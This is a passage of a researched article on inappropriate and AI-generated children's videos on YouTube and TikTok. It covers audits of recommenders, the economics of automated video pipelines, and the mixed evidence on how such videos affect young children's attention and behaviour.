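*Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (Xue, Nishimine and colleagues, 2026), a more recent audit, did give its simulated viewers an age. It analysed 4,492 short videos that TikTok, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts had recommended to 396 artificial profiles in April and May 2023. The profiles represented 8-year-olds, 16-year-olds and 16-year-olds who were struggling with their mental health, with equal numbers of boys and girls and of Black and white users.

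In total, 32 people rated the videos. They marked whether each one was clearly intended for children, whether it was "problematic" for under-13s, for example because of nudity or violence, and whether it was "mentally distressing". Of the 719 videos intended for children, 259 (36%) were problematic or distressing.

The 36% shouldn't be compared with the 3.5% from the random walks, because the 3.5% is a share of viewing sessions and the 36% is a share of videos. Xue and colleagues also counted a video as unsafe if even one rater thought so. If four raters each had a 10% chance of marking a harmless video as unsafe, it would be counted as unsafe 34% of the time. The average scores were much lower, at 0.16 for problematic content and 0.17 for distressing content on a scale from 0 to 1.

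The researchers also defined distress broadly. Besides true crime and frightening animals, they included videos of luxurious lifestyles and make-up tips that might encourage unrealistic beauty standards. A video about a celebrity's $2,000 pizza might make a teenager envious, but it is very different from a cartoon of a pig being tortured. The results combine the profiles of all ages, so they don't show what the 8-year-olds alone were offered.

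In the audit, videos intended for children had more views, likes and comments than other videos. Distressing videos had fewer views and likes, and problematic videos were not clearly more or less popular. These results fit the view counts of the older Elsagate videos, although the audit had no data on watch time.

The experiment reported in *#BigTech @Minors* also suggests that platforms can often recognise a young viewer. Users who behaved like 8-year-olds received almost seven times as much child-directed content as those who behaved like 16-year-olds. Profiles that behaved like struggling teenagers received over 30% more problematic content and over 70% more distressing content than other teenage profiles. If YouTube can use a child's behaviour to choose more appealing videos, it could presumably use the same signals to choose safer ones, even on a parent's account.

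### Innocent videos and the wrong audience

In 2019 Jonas Kaiser, Yasodara Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch found a different failure while mapping YouTube in Brazil. The videos were harmless, and the danger came from the people YouTube showed them to. The researchers started from 1,851 channels, many of them political or popular, and followed YouTube's channel recommendations for five steps to build a network of 12,341 channels. One part of the network consisted of sexually suggestive channels, and video recommendations from those channels led to family videos of small children.

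A mother near Rio de Janeiro described one case to The New York Times, whose report the NZ Herald reprinted. Her 10-year-old daughter had uploaded a video of herself and a friend playing in a backyard pool, and it soon had 400,000 views. YouTube's software had been recommending it to people who watched other videos of partly dressed children. In many cases, the software recommended such videos to users who had been watching sexual content.

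Most viewers would never have come across this material. *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole* (Kaiser and Rauchfleisch, 2019) reports that the problematic channels could be reached from more than half of the channels in the network it studied, but that most of those were more than ten clicks away. An audit that followed random ten-click paths would probably have missed the problem. A count of what viewers encounter would also leave out the children on screen, who were at risk too.

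The recommender played a larger part here than it did in Elsagate. Nobody had made these videos to exploit the ranking, and the families had not given them misleading titles. The software grouped the videos together based on what certain adults watched, and its recommendations brought them an audience. A filter checking each video for violence or nudity would have passed most of them, as would a careful human reviewer. To notice the problem, YouTube would have had to look at which videos its software recommended together, and to whom.

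The researchers wanted YouTube to stop recommending videos of children. YouTube refused, saying that recommendations are the largest source of traffic and that creators depend on them, but it said it would limit recommendations of videos that put children at risk. It also denied that its recommendations led viewers towards more extreme material. While the Times was asking for comment, YouTube removed the channel-recommendation feature that the researchers had used, saying that few people clicked on it. Without that feature, nobody can repeat their audit.

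## What changed when AI began to make children's videos?

Making Elsagate videos took human labor. Webs and Tiaras needed actors and costumes, and a man at Super Zeus TV said its team had about 100 people. By 2025, one person could produce a cartoon with a few online tools, and some producers had automated almost all of the work. YouTube still paid for views, so the main changes were in producers' costs and the kinds of mistakes in the videos.

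### How a generative pipeline works

A generative pipeline is a chain of AI tools that writes, draws, voices and uploads a video with little human work. Zhang (2026), in *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知*, an article from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the main steps. For a cartoon about a pig who goes to the dentist, they would run roughly like this:

1. The producer asks a language model for a script, and gets back a rhyme about teeth and a description of each shot.
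2. An image generator draws the pig and the dentist from those descriptions.
3. A video generator turns each picture into a short moving clip.
4. A speech generator voices the characters, and a music generator supplies a tune.
5. Editing software joins the clips and the sound.
6. A publishing program uploads the video with a title, tags and a thumbnail.
7. The producer looks at which videos gained views and makes more like them.

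No step in this chain checks the pictures against the words. If the script tells children to fasten their seat belts and the image generator leaves the belts out, the video goes online that way unless the producer watches it first.

In the last step of the pipeline, according to Zhang, some accounts keep trying new thumbnails, characters and pictures, and use the view counts to find out which ones the platform recommends. Producers in 2017 also learned by trial and error, but each attempt could take a day of filming.

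*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) likens the method to opening a lock by trying every combination. In June 2025, the researchers examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and accounts that specialise in automated production posted over 80% of those. The hashtags covered subjects such as health, history and Donald Trump, so the result doesn't show how many children's channels work this way.

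Adavia Davis, a 22-year-old video producer, told Fortune that he spends about two hours a day overseeing five YouTube channels. As Roytburg reports in *This 22-year-old college dropout* (2025), his business partner built a program called TubeGen that automates nearly every step of making the videos. The language model Claude generates scripts and visuals, and software from ElevenLabs supplies the narration. Davis's most lucrative channel makes six-hour history documentaries for people who want to fall asleep, but he also has *Minecraft* channels aimed at children. He says he turned to AI because competitors were uploading more than he was while he waited for his scriptwriter.

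Watch time determines Davis's pay, and he told Roytburg, "I do everything in my power to trick watch time." In some compilation videos, he flashes a spider on the screen for a split second so that viewers rewind to check what they saw. In short clips, he has misspelled words on purpose to make people pause and correct him.

Other producers are closer to ordinary animators. Most of the AI channels that The New York Times examined for a February 2026 article were anonymous, but Syeda Jaria Hassan of Sargodha, Pakistan, agreed to talk. Lajka's *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* reports that Hassan had taught children aged four to eight at a Montessori school and learned to make videos with Whisk, an image tool from Google, and Runway, a video generator. She now works full-time on her channel, Suno Kids TV, which shows animated animals and sing-along songs. When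 Lajka asked whether the visual effects might distract children, Hassan answered that television and other YouTube channels had relied on such effects for years.

A repost under the original headline, *How A.I.-Generated Videos Are Distorting Your Child’s YouTube Feed*, has more of the interview. Hassan would not say what the channel earns, only that if videos "get nice views, it will give you a nice living". She had shown some of them to her former pupils, who she said loved them and learned letters and spellings. That may well be true, but a child's delight is weak evidence that a video is good, since Laura June's daughter loved the counterfeit *Peppa Pig*.

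### Selling the method

YouTube has tutorials on making children's videos with AI. Sullivan (2026), in *AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding Children’s Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed*, describes one in which a popular creator presents AI animation for young children as a "huge opportunity" that would produce "many millionaires". A beginner could make such an animation from a simple prompt in minutes. More than 335,000 people had viewed the tutorial. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who studies what toddlers watch on YouTube, summed up the usual advice in *Behind the Screen* (2026), a panel discussion at Brookings, an American research institute. She said creators are told to make "faceless" videos, in which the producer never appears, and to make enough of them that "something will trend".

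In *Slop for Kids*, Mintz and Bozzi (2025) tried to find out how common such tutorials are by searching YouTube for videos published between 2022 and 2024 that mentioned both AI and children. They identified 676 likely tutorials among 9,277 English results and 585 among 7,624 Portuguese results. That is far more than the 228 AI-made children's videos they confirmed by watching. But the search favoured tutorials, because people who make them have good reason to mention AI, while people who make nursery rhyme videos don't. The two counts also went through different filters.

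Some producers earn money both from making videos and from teaching others to make them. Tang and Wikström, researchers at Queensland University of Technology, interviewed Xiaonan, who started an "AI side job" after an internet company laid him off. He runs six TikTok accounts with more than 100,000 followers each and made over $5,500 from TikTok in one month. He also charges for his best prompts, headlines and hashtags, and for ways around the platforms' rules. Davis also sells an online course. People who sell lessons have a reason to exaggerate what the videos earn, and they get paid even if their students never find an audience.

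### What a video has to earn

The break-even calculation for the costumed skits of 2017 was based on assumed earnings of $1 per thousand views and filming costs of $1,000 a day. The same calculation works for AI-made videos, with new figures for earnings and costs.

Davis's accounts suggest that $1 per thousand views is about right. He reports revenue of $40,000 to $60,000 a month from roughly two million views a day, or between $0.67 and $1 per thousand. Roytburg saw screenshots and payout records that supported a total of about $700,000 a year. Other estimates are higher. In its *AI Slop Report*, Kapwing, which sells video-editing tools, credits the Indian channel Bandar Apna Dost with 2.07 billion views and $4.25 million a year, or about $2 per thousand. Kapwing calculated that revenue by applying an average rate to the views, without using the channel's accounts. Children's videos may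 pay less than either estimate, because the law restricts targeted advertising to children.

Costs have fallen much more than payments. Davis's six-hour documentaries cost as little as $60 each. For short clips, the best evidence comes from a 21-year-old student in the Philippines, who told NPR (2025), the American public broadcaster, that a clip about a kitten and its father took him one or two hours to make with ChatGPT, the video generator KlingAI and some editing software. If we assume his time is worth $3 an hour and the tools cost $1 per clip, a clip that takes two hours to make costs $7. A fully automated clip might cost $1, which is also an assumption.

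| Video | Cost | Views needed at $1 per thousand | Videos that one 39-million-view hit would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of filming in costume | $1,000 (assumed) | 1,000,000 | 39 |
| Six-hour AI documentary | $60 (reported) | 60,000 | 650 |
| Short AI clip, two hours' work | $7 (assumed) | 7,000 | About 5,600 |
| Short AI clip, fully automated | $1 (assumed) | 1,000 | 39,000 |

The hit in the last column is a real video, an AI-generated version of the Brazilian nursery rhyme "Boi da cara preta" that Mintz and Bozzi found among their 228 videos. The median video had around 2,500 views, which would earn $2.50 and cover the cost of only the cheapest kind of clip in the table.

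But a producer who makes hundreds of videos cares about the average, which one hit can raise a lot. The 39 million views average about 171,000, or $171, for each of the 228 videos. Even at $60 a video, the producer makes money overall, although the typical video loses most of what it cost.

The sample makes the business look more profitable than it is. Mintz and Bozzi had already discarded the least-watched videos, and the hit came from a channel with an even more popular video, so a beginner could not expect to do as well. If hits were ten times rarer, the average would fall to about $17 per video, too little to cover the documentary but still more than twice the cost of the $7 clip. At such low costs, a producer can fail thousands of times before a success, while a team filming in costume would have run out of money long before.

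Low production costs also help Davis's competitors. Davis says his worst mistake was posting a video that showed how TubeGen made his history documentaries, because scores of imitators appeared within days. He expects large media companies to crowd out creators like him by about 2027. If he is right, producers will spend much of the saving on more videos for the same audience, and each video will earn less.

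### Fifty videos a day

According to Sullivan, the channel Jo Jo Funland posted its first video in August 2025 and had more than 10,000 videos seven months later. That is about 50 a day. *Sesame Street* has put about 3,900 videos on YouTube in 20 years, a total Jo Jo Funland would pass in less than three months at that rate.

*Sesame Street* is mainly a television programme, so its YouTube uploads are a poor measure of its work. The rate of 50 videos a day is more useful for judging supervision. At that rate, a person working on nothing else for eight hours would have less than ten minutes for each video, including the time to write, correct and upload it.

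There are other channels like Jo Jo Funland. Zhang repeats a report by the Spanish newspaper El País about a channel that had uploaded more than 4,000 road-safety videos since April 2025. Other accounts had posted over 60 videos within days, each more than ten minutes long.

The number of uploads doesn't measure how much children watch. One of Jo Jo Funland's videos, "Vroom Vroom! Car Ride Song", had almost 50,000 views after five months, which would earn about $50 at $1 per thousand views. If all 10,000 of the channel's videos had done as well, it would have made $500,000. But Sullivan doesn't report the channel's total views, and this video may have had more than most, since a reporter is unlikely to choose an example that few people watched.

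### How much of the feed is AI-made?

Lajka and colleagues at the Times watched videos from popular children's channels, including CoComelon, *Bluey* and Ms. Rachel, in a private browser with no viewing history. They then scrolled through the Shorts that YouTube recommended, in 15-minute sessions over several weeks. They reviewed more than 1,000 videos in total.

The best-remembered result, that more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals, comes from one 15-minute session that followed CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus". The article gives no percentage for the other sessions or for all 1,000 videos combined. If the session included about 30 videos, a 40% result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 25% to 58%. The Times may also have picked the session because it was striking. At the Brookings panel, Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay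 gave the 40% as the share of recommendations that follow "popular preschool shows", a much broader claim than one session can support.

Kapwing's count for YouTube used a larger sample but was not about children's videos. In October 2025 its staff opened a new account and scrolled through the first 500 Shorts. They counted 104 (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical videos that are often AI-made. Sullivan repeats the 21% as a share of "YouTube's feed", but it comes from one new account in one month. In a later report, the company also blurred its categories by calling the same 104 videos "AI brainrot".

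Kapwing's later *The TikTok AI Slop Report* does cover children's videos. In May 2026, the company's staff reviewed 10,742 videos from TikTok's pages for popular hashtags in 20 categories. They judged 1,147 of the 2,000 children's videos (57.4%) to be AI slop. The share ranged from about one in ten under #babytok to 97 of the 100 videos under #cartoonkids. Without #cartoonkids, the category's share is still 55%.

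Kapwing describes its result as applying to videos "served to new users and children", but the study looked at hashtag pages and did not simulate a child's feed. The comparison between categories is more useful than the 57.4% figure, because the staff used the same method throughout. The next-highest category, science and education, had 35%, and fashion had 1.3%. Children's hashtags seem to attract unusually large amounts of this material, even if the exact share is wrong.

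All these numbers depend on recognising AI, which is difficult. The Times used YouTube's own labels where they existed, looked for visual errors, and ran a detection program on the pictures and sometimes the sound. Kapwing does not say how it identified AI videos for its YouTube count. For its TikTok count, Kapwing's staff judged the videos themselves, counting those with obviously AI-generated visuals and low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voices.

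Labels don't reliably identify AI videos. YouTube requires them only for realistic content, so an animated pig doesn't need one, and Stanusch and colleagues found that only about half of the AI videos in TikTok's search results had a label. People judging by eye miss the best-made AI videos, and they will miss more as the tools improve. They can also mistake other videos for AI, since low-budget computer animation looked odd long before generative AI. On balance, the counts probably understate how many videos use AI.

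Kapwing sells video-making tools, so it benefits from publicity about AI video. A high count wouldn't obviously suit the company better than a low one, but no newspaper or university without that interest has yet replicated its TikTok count.

### Different mistakes

The 2017 *Peppa Pig* counterfeit was frightening because somebody had drawn a giant needle, but the worst part of many AI-made videos is probably unintentional.

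Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most systematic description of these faults in *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing*. They collected 605 videos from TikTok, YouTube and the Chinese platform RedNote, all marked as AI-generated and tagged with words such as "children" or "early education". Three specialists in child education then noted every risk they saw for children aged about three to six, choosing from 26 labels. The resulting dataset, CAVSR, also serves as a test for detection software.

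Distorted bodies and false ideas about the body were among the most frequent labels. One video featured a two-headed cat. Dangerous behaviour that a child might copy, missing safety cues and events that make no sense were also relatively common. The researchers blame the video generators, which control anatomy poorly and have trouble keeping a figure the same from one frame to the next. A video can therefore be incoherent even when each moment looks plausible.

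Horror and distressing emotion were also prominent, and Mi and colleagues suspect that exaggerated AI effects make them worse. Racial or cultural discrimination, cybersecurity risks and violations involving sensitive topics were much rarer. The common labels they discuss don't include violence as such.

Jo Jo Funland's car song has several of these faults at once. The children ride in the front without seat belts, and later walk down the middle of the road with cars behind them. At one point the boy sits in what looks like the bonnet of a car travelling backwards. Both children's hair and clothes keep changing. The lyrics include the line "red means stop, and green means right".

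Carla Engelbrecht, who has worked for *Sesame Street* and now tracks such videos, showed Sullivan others that could lead to injuries. In one, a baby swallows whole grapes, which can choke an infant. Others show a baby eating honey, which carries a risk of botulism, and a teacher eating raw elderberries, which are toxic. The scenes look cheerful, and a parent who doesn't know that raw elderberries are toxic would see nothing wrong with the teacher eating them.

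Some AI-made videos teach false facts, which can seem funny. A song about the 50 American states has subtitles that read "Ribio Island" and "Conmecticut", and a lesson on vowels shows consonants. Some errors appear only halfway through, so a parent who checks the first few seconds will miss them. June recognised the false *Peppa Pig* from the voices, but parents have no genuine version to compare with an original AI cartoon.

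Adults notice many of the same faults in AI videos generally. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the phrase "AI slop". People complained most often about how the pictures looked, including merged bodies, warped faces and garbled writing. They also complained about incoherent plots and invented facts. Most of these videos were not children's videos, and someone who calls a video slop has already decided that it is bad. Still, the overlap with CAVSR suggests that the faults come more from the tools and the lack of checking than from the audience. Some faults are deliberate, such as Davis's misspellings.

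These faults are hard to compare with those of 2017 because nobody has applied the CAVSR labels to the older videos. Papadamou and colleagues asked whether a video was disturbing, so a song with the wrong state names could have passed as suitable for toddlers. Some of the costumed skits surely contained unsafe behaviour and nonsensical plots too, but reporters had little reason to record these alongside the injections and violence. CAVSR, in turn, may miss violent videos, because it contains only those whose makers or platforms disclosed the use of AI, and a producer of bloody counterfeits might prefer not to disclose it.

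The difference in emphasis is probably still real. An AI-generated character can grow a third leg between shots, which can't happen to an actor in a Spider-Man costume. AI video can also misspell Connecticut, which an animator working by hand would be unlikely to do by accident. Most AI slop for children is careless and sometimes dangerous to imitate, but it isn't violent, sexual, frightening or abusive, so it falls outside the definition of an Elsagate video.

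### Elsagate themes that came back

Some AI-made videos resemble the Elsagate ones. The Times sent YouTube a clip in which animals are chased and change colour after an injection, much like 2017 footage of Spider-Man injecting Elsa with brightly coloured liquid. YouTube removed the clip for breaking its child-safety policy. Radesky showed the Brookings audience a cartoon in which an ice-cream cone turns into a baby animal beside its pregnant mother, and another in which a surprise egg rolls out of Old MacDonald's barn. Producers also still add whatever is popular to nursery rhymes. They used to add superheroes, and Radesky has since found AI-made alphabet videos that use the Olympics.

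Counterfeit characters have also returned. Kapwing found a TikTok video in which *Sesame Street* characters count cookies and the numbers don't match. The video's description contained dozens of search terms, and its comments were full of nonsense letters, much like those under the Webs and Tiaras videos.

The Chinese examples are more violent. TMTPost's *被AI“邪典”投喂的一代，儿童动画变成了“毒药”*, an August 2026 article on a Chinese technology site, begins with a kindergarten-age girl who searched for Nezha, the boy hero of a popular animated film. She found a video of him with a bloody axe, labelled as early education for ages three to six, and told her mother she was scared. The article also describes sexualised versions of Elsa and a series in which Peppa Pig hits her little brother. Producers change one character in a name to get it past the filters, as an English-speaking producer might write "Elssa".

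According to the article, these producers started with simple, meaningless clips. When views fell, they added bullying and humiliation, and later more realistic scenes in which an AI-generated child enters an insect-filled hell. This would be a clear case of producers making videos nastier because the ranking system promoted nastier videos, but the article gives no view counts for each stage, and in 2017 the crudest costumed videos had smaller audiences than the mild ones. The account may describe some channels but not the whole genre.

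Another new genre uses fruit and vegetables with faces. Many of these videos are soap operas about adultery. TMTPost reports that after Chinese platforms removed one such series, producers retold the story with fast food as the characters. *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026) describes violent videos in this genre on TikTok, in which cute, brightly coloured vegetables torture and dismember each other. In one video, a carrot kills a potato with a saw. Another imitates the opening of an Islamic State propaganda film.

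The videos pair a sweet cartoon style with cruelty, much like the false *Peppa Pig*, and Pugnana suggests that the innocent look may help them get past TikTok's moderation. There is less reason to think that their makers intend them for toddlers. The comments include jokes about terrorist groups and mass shootings, which suggests an older audience, and Pugnana found the videos by monitoring extremist material. Pugnana did not count the videos or establish who watched them. The videos may have more in common with the adult mash-ups known as YouTube Poop.

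How often any of this reaches young children is unknown. Lajka doesn't report how many of the 1,000 videos were violent or frightening, so their share can't be compared with the 4.9% of children's search results that Papadamou and colleagues labelled disturbing.

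## What is known about harm to young children?

A video could frighten a child, encourage the child to copy something dangerous, teach something false, make it harder to concentrate afterwards, or take up time that a better programme would have filled. Even an exact count of bad videos would not measure these effects, and each needs different evidence. A researcher can test concentration within minutes of a video ending, but may need years to see whether a child's language has suffered.

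We found no controlled study of Elsagate videos or AI-made children's videos, meaning one that compares children shown the videos with similar children shown something else. The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI 'slop' to 'brain rot'* also reports a lack of controlled research on AI slop. The closest experiments used ordinary television cartoons, and nearly all measured attention and self-control.

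### Nine minutes of SpongeBob

In *The Immediate Impact of Different Types of Television*, Lillard and Peterson (2011) randomly assigned 60 four-year-olds to three groups of 20. One group watched nine minutes of *SpongeBob SquarePants*, a frantic cartoon about a sponge who lives under the sea. Another watched *Caillou*, a realistic cartoon about a preschool boy, and the third drew with crayons. The scene changed completely every 11 seconds on average in *SpongeBob* and every 34 seconds in *Caillou*.

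The children then took four tests of executive function, the mental skills used to keep a goal in mind, ignore distractions and wait. In one, a child could ring a bell to get two pieces of a snack at once, or wait five and a half minutes to get ten. In another, the child had to touch their toes when told "touch your head". The other two involved repeating numbers backwards and moving disks between pegs under a set of rules.

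| Average result | *SpongeBob* | *Caillou* | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds waited for the snack | 146 | 257 | 242 |
| Head-and-toes score | 19.7 | 33.2 | 30.6 |
| Solved the disk puzzle | 15% | 35% | 70% |
| Backward-numbers score | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

Lillard and Peterson combined the last three tests into one score. After adjusting for age, the activity a child had just done explained 15% of the variation in that score. It also explained 12% of the variation in waiting time. The gap in waiting time between the two cartoons was about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for nine minutes of television. But with only 20 children in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from 0.1 to 1.4. On the combined score, the *SpongeBob* group did clearly worse than the children who drew, but its difference from the *Caillou* group was borderline.

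Nobody tested the children's executive function before they watched the cartoons, although their parents had rated the three groups' attention as similar. The experiment also couldn't show how long the effect lasted. Nor could it show what in *SpongeBob* caused the effect, because the two cartoons differ in both speed and strangeness.

### Speed or strangeness?

Lillard, Drell and colleagues reported in *Further Examination of the Immediate Impact of Television on Children's Executive Function* (2015) that 160 children aged four and six did worse on executive function tests after watching either of two fast, fantastical cartoons than after watching a slow, realistic one or playing. "Fantastical" means that impossible things happen, such as a character running into a painted tunnel as if it were real. In a further experiment with 60 four-year-olds, a fast, fantastical educational show lowered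 scores as much as an entertainment show did.

To separate the effects of speed and fantasy, the same team showed 80 four-year-olds cartoons with every combination of the two. Fantasy lowered scores, but speed made no difference. *The Short-Term Impact of Animation on the Executive Function of Children* reached the same result with 218 children aged four to seven.

Results from other experiments conflict. *The immediate impacts of TV programs on preschoolers' executive functions and attention* (Arian Namazi and Sadeghi, 2024) reviewed 15 papers covering 1,855 children aged two to seven. Most of the experiments on fantasy found that it weakened children's ability to hold back an automatic response. One with 187 children found the opposite, and another found no effect on their ability to switch between rules. Only seven of the studies tested children both before and after the video. The programmes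 ranged from *Sesame Street* to *Tom and Jerry*, and none were Elsagate or AI-made videos.

*Tom and Jerry* comes closest to Elsagate because it is full of comic violence. Li, Hsueh and colleagues (2020), in *Viewing Fantastical Events in Animated Television Shows*, found that preschoolers scored lower after watching it than after *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse*. But as Arian Namazi and Sadeghi point out, the experiment can't separate the effect of the violence from the effect of the impossible events.

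A 2025 meta-analysis by Ashley Hinten and colleagues also found a negative effect of fantasy, pooling 16 studies with 1,297 children. It found no significant effect of speed across 19 studies with 1,431 children, according to Dolan (2025), *Fantastical content, not editing speed, depletes children's cognitive resources*. Dolan calls the fantasy effect moderate, but Hinten told him that it was "not especially large" and that the studies varied a great deal. Hinten's doctoral thesis (2021), *The short- and long-term effects of television pace and fantasy rates*, included two meta-analyses of the same question and found only weak, non-significant relationships for both features. The fantasy finding is therefore not very secure, since it seems to depend on which studies are pooled and how.

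*Toddlers Viewing Fantastical Cartoons* (Essex, Bedford and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful test of fantasy and involved the youngest children. It used pairs of clips from the same *Looney Tunes* episodes, with the same characters and similar amounts of flicker. One clip in each pair contained an impossible event, such as Daffy Duck multiplying to perform a dance routine. Thirty-six 18-month-olds watched one set of clips for seven minutes and the other set for seven minutes about a week later.

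Between clips, the toddlers played a game on a screen that tracked their eyes. A distracting picture appeared on one side and then a reward on the other, and the toddlers gradually learned to look straight to the reward side. By the last round, the share of trials in which they did so had risen by 45 percentage points with the ordinary clips and 28 points with the fantastical ones. Essex and colleagues estimate a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The overall difference between the two kinds of clip was not statistically significant, and the result depends on a gap that opened over the session. Only about 25 toddlers had usable data at the end.

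Many AI-made videos contain impossible events, often by accident. In one that the Times found, an animated horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. These experiments give some reason to expect that a child would concentrate a little less well for a while after watching it. But they give the same reason to worry about *Looney Tunes*, and the genuine *Peppa Pig* would count as fantastical too, because its animals talk. The experiments also don't show that a brief effect in a laboratory adds up over years of viewing at home. *The effects of tv/video viewing hours on later ADHD symptoms* notes that this is still unclear.

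### What toddlers watch at home

Woods, Radesky and colleagues looked for a link between two-year-olds' self-control and the quality of the YouTube videos they had recently watched. They gave the children three self-control tests, such as waiting for a bell before taking a sweet, and scored the videos. A video gained points for educational content and good behaviour, and lost points for bad behaviour, branded products, attention-grabbing effects and scenes of pleasures such as eating sweets or unwrapping toys.

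The researchers had expected children with weaker self-control to watch worse videos, but found no significant link. The correlations between the three tests and video quality were −0.02, −0.11 and −0.12, so if anything the children with better scores watched slightly worse videos. With viewing histories from only 158 children, the study could have missed a weak link but probably not a strong one.

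In one contrary result, toddlers who couldn't complete any part of the waiting test were more likely than the rest to be YouTube viewers (89% versus 70%). The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, and it doesn't show whether the YouTube viewing or the trouble waiting came first. A parent may well turn to YouTube more often because a child is restless.

The same problem affects most research on screen time. *Associations Between Early Screen Exposure and Neurocognitive Outcomes in Children*, a 2026 review, found that children aged two to five who spent more time on screens commonly had poorer attention and self-control. Most of the studies it reviewed were observational, so they can't establish that screens were the cause.

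### Fright, imitation and false beliefs

Evidence of fright comes mostly from families' accounts. The girl who found Nezha with a bloody axe told her mother she was scared, but Laura June's daughter said she loved the false *Peppa Pig*. Other research records what children could see, but not how they reacted. Of the thumbnails that Radesky's group collected from YouTube searches, 44.6% had "creepy, bizarre and disturbing" content, according to Scimex's *Children are likely being recommended inappropriate videos on YouTube*. Michigan Medicine's *Young Kids' YouTube Viewing Dominated by Consumerism, Ads* describes an earlier report by Radesky for Common Sense Media, which found at least mild physical violence in 30% of the videos that children aged eight and under had watched. The violence counted included video games such as *Fortnite*, which many children would find exciting rather than frightening.

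Better evidence would be hard to get because ethics boards are unlikely to let researchers show three-year-olds a pig being tortured to find out whether it gives them nightmares. Researchers could instead ask parents to record how their children slept and behaved, then compare those records with what the children happened to watch.

Imitation is also difficult to study because a harm can be serious but too rare for a small experiment to detect. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one child in 10,000 who watches a baby swallow whole grapes then tries it. An experiment with 60 children would have a 0.6% chance of including even one such child. If 50,000 children watched the video at home, about five would try it. The lack of a documented injury therefore isn't very reassuring. Woods and colleagues note that two-year-olds still have a limited ability to apply what they see on a screen to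 real life. This probably makes them less likely than older children to copy a dangerous act, but it also limits what they can learn from a good programme.

The worry about false beliefs is largely a prediction. McCall Booth, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, told the Times that children who grow up watching realistic-looking but improbable scenes may find it harder to recognise fake videos later. Cartoon characters have always done impossible things, so the concern applies mainly to AI videos that look like real footage.

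Toddlers notice some things that make no sense. According to Essex and colleagues, children of about 18 months can distinguish a television sequence in the right order from a shuffled one, but can't yet use the story to explain an impossible event. An older child can reason that SpongeBob's body bends because he is a sponge. No one knows what a toddler concludes from a boy whose clothes keep changing.

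Simple factual errors would be much easier to study. Researchers could show one group of preschoolers the AI-made lesson that presents consonants as vowels, show another group a correct lesson, and test both the next day. They could then teach the first group the correct vowels, so the experiment would do little harm.

### Better programmes crowded out

Radesky's other main concern, which she raised at the Brookings panel, is that a flood of slop pushes better programmes down the feed, so people who put real work into a children's video get fewer views. She also said that high-quality educational media is correlated with better language skills, and low-quality media with more behavioural and sleep problems.

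Reviews of the research support the point that content matters. *Beyond Screen Time*, a 2026 review of 27 studies, concludes that videos unsuitable for a child's age predict worse outcomes whatever the total viewing time. But families who choose better programmes often differ in other ways. In the study by Woods and colleagues, for example, children from richer families watched higher-quality videos, and family income could also affect their language.

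How much a child loses also depends on what the AI video replaces. Woods and colleagues found much educational content in only 16.7% of the videos they could score for it. If an AI video replaced one of the scored videos at random, the child would lose no substantial lesson five times out of six. Newer videos had more attention-grabbing effects than older ones, but also slightly more educational content. The loss would be much larger if AI videos mainly replaced programmes such as *Sesame Street*, but Radesky gave no figures for how many views those programmes have lost.

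### "Cognitive decline" in the headlines

In August 2026, news outlets turned a short essay about AI-made vegetable cartoons into a claim that AI was damaging children's minds. Pugnana and two colleagues at ITSTIME, an Italian centre that studies terrorism, had written the essay for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET). They had found the violent fruit-and-vegetable cartoons while monitoring TikTok. In one, a "Carrot Khalifah" promises his army that the Carrot State will rise again. Some of the videos carried hashtags that supporters of Islamic State use. The researchers worried that such clips "may make violence seem funny, normal or even exciting to emulate".

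A week later, Euronews' *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies among kids* (2026) presented the essay as a "study". The article's web address had "causes" instead of "could cause".

The Next Web checked the essay and found that Pugnana and colleagues had not run an experiment or tested anyone's thinking. The essay had no sample of children, no stated age range and no control group. It used "brain rot" in the popular sense, meaning the effect of too much fast, fragmented media, not as a diagnosis. The Next Web concluded that the essay could support only the claim that a worrying trend exists and deserves proper study.

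The Next Web's correction is right about the headlines but a little generous to the essay. It describes the essay's wording as conditional throughout, but Pugnana and colleagues also write that the trend "shows how AI-generated content ecosystems can gradually desensitise audiences", which they had not measured. The Next Web also writes that violent slop is "plainly reaching children", although the essay contains no data on viewers' ages.

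### Advice without trials

The American Academy of Pediatrics, the professional body for US children's doctors, has issued advice without waiting for trials. It tells parents to avoid AI-generated or highly sensationalised videos for young children and cautions against short-form video, according to The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, a reprint of the Times investigation.

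Radesky urges caution because small children look at whatever is bright and new, which normally helps them learn about the world. A video full of sparkles and explosions can hold their gaze without giving them anything to think about. At worst, she told the Times, it could be "cognitively overloading". Rachel Barr, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown, says short videos move too fast for children under five and rarely have room for a story. The experiments on television don't support her point about speed, but a video without a story still gives a child little to follow.

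Critics of the alarm can reply that the known effects are small and brief, that they come from cartoons generations of children have watched, and that parents already have enough to feel guilty about. Hinten warned against strong conclusions such as "SpongeBob SquarePants is bad", because children in experiments don't choose what they watch, for how long or with whom.

Still, the paediatricians' advice is reasonable even if the harm turns out to be small. Parents lose almost nothing by swapping a meaningless video for a good one, and they don't need a trial to reject a video of a baby eating whole grapes. That justifies the advice, but it doesn't justify telling parents that the videos cause cognitive decline. The advice is also less convincing as a rule about AI in particular, because the arguments apply to meaningless or dangerous videos however people make them.

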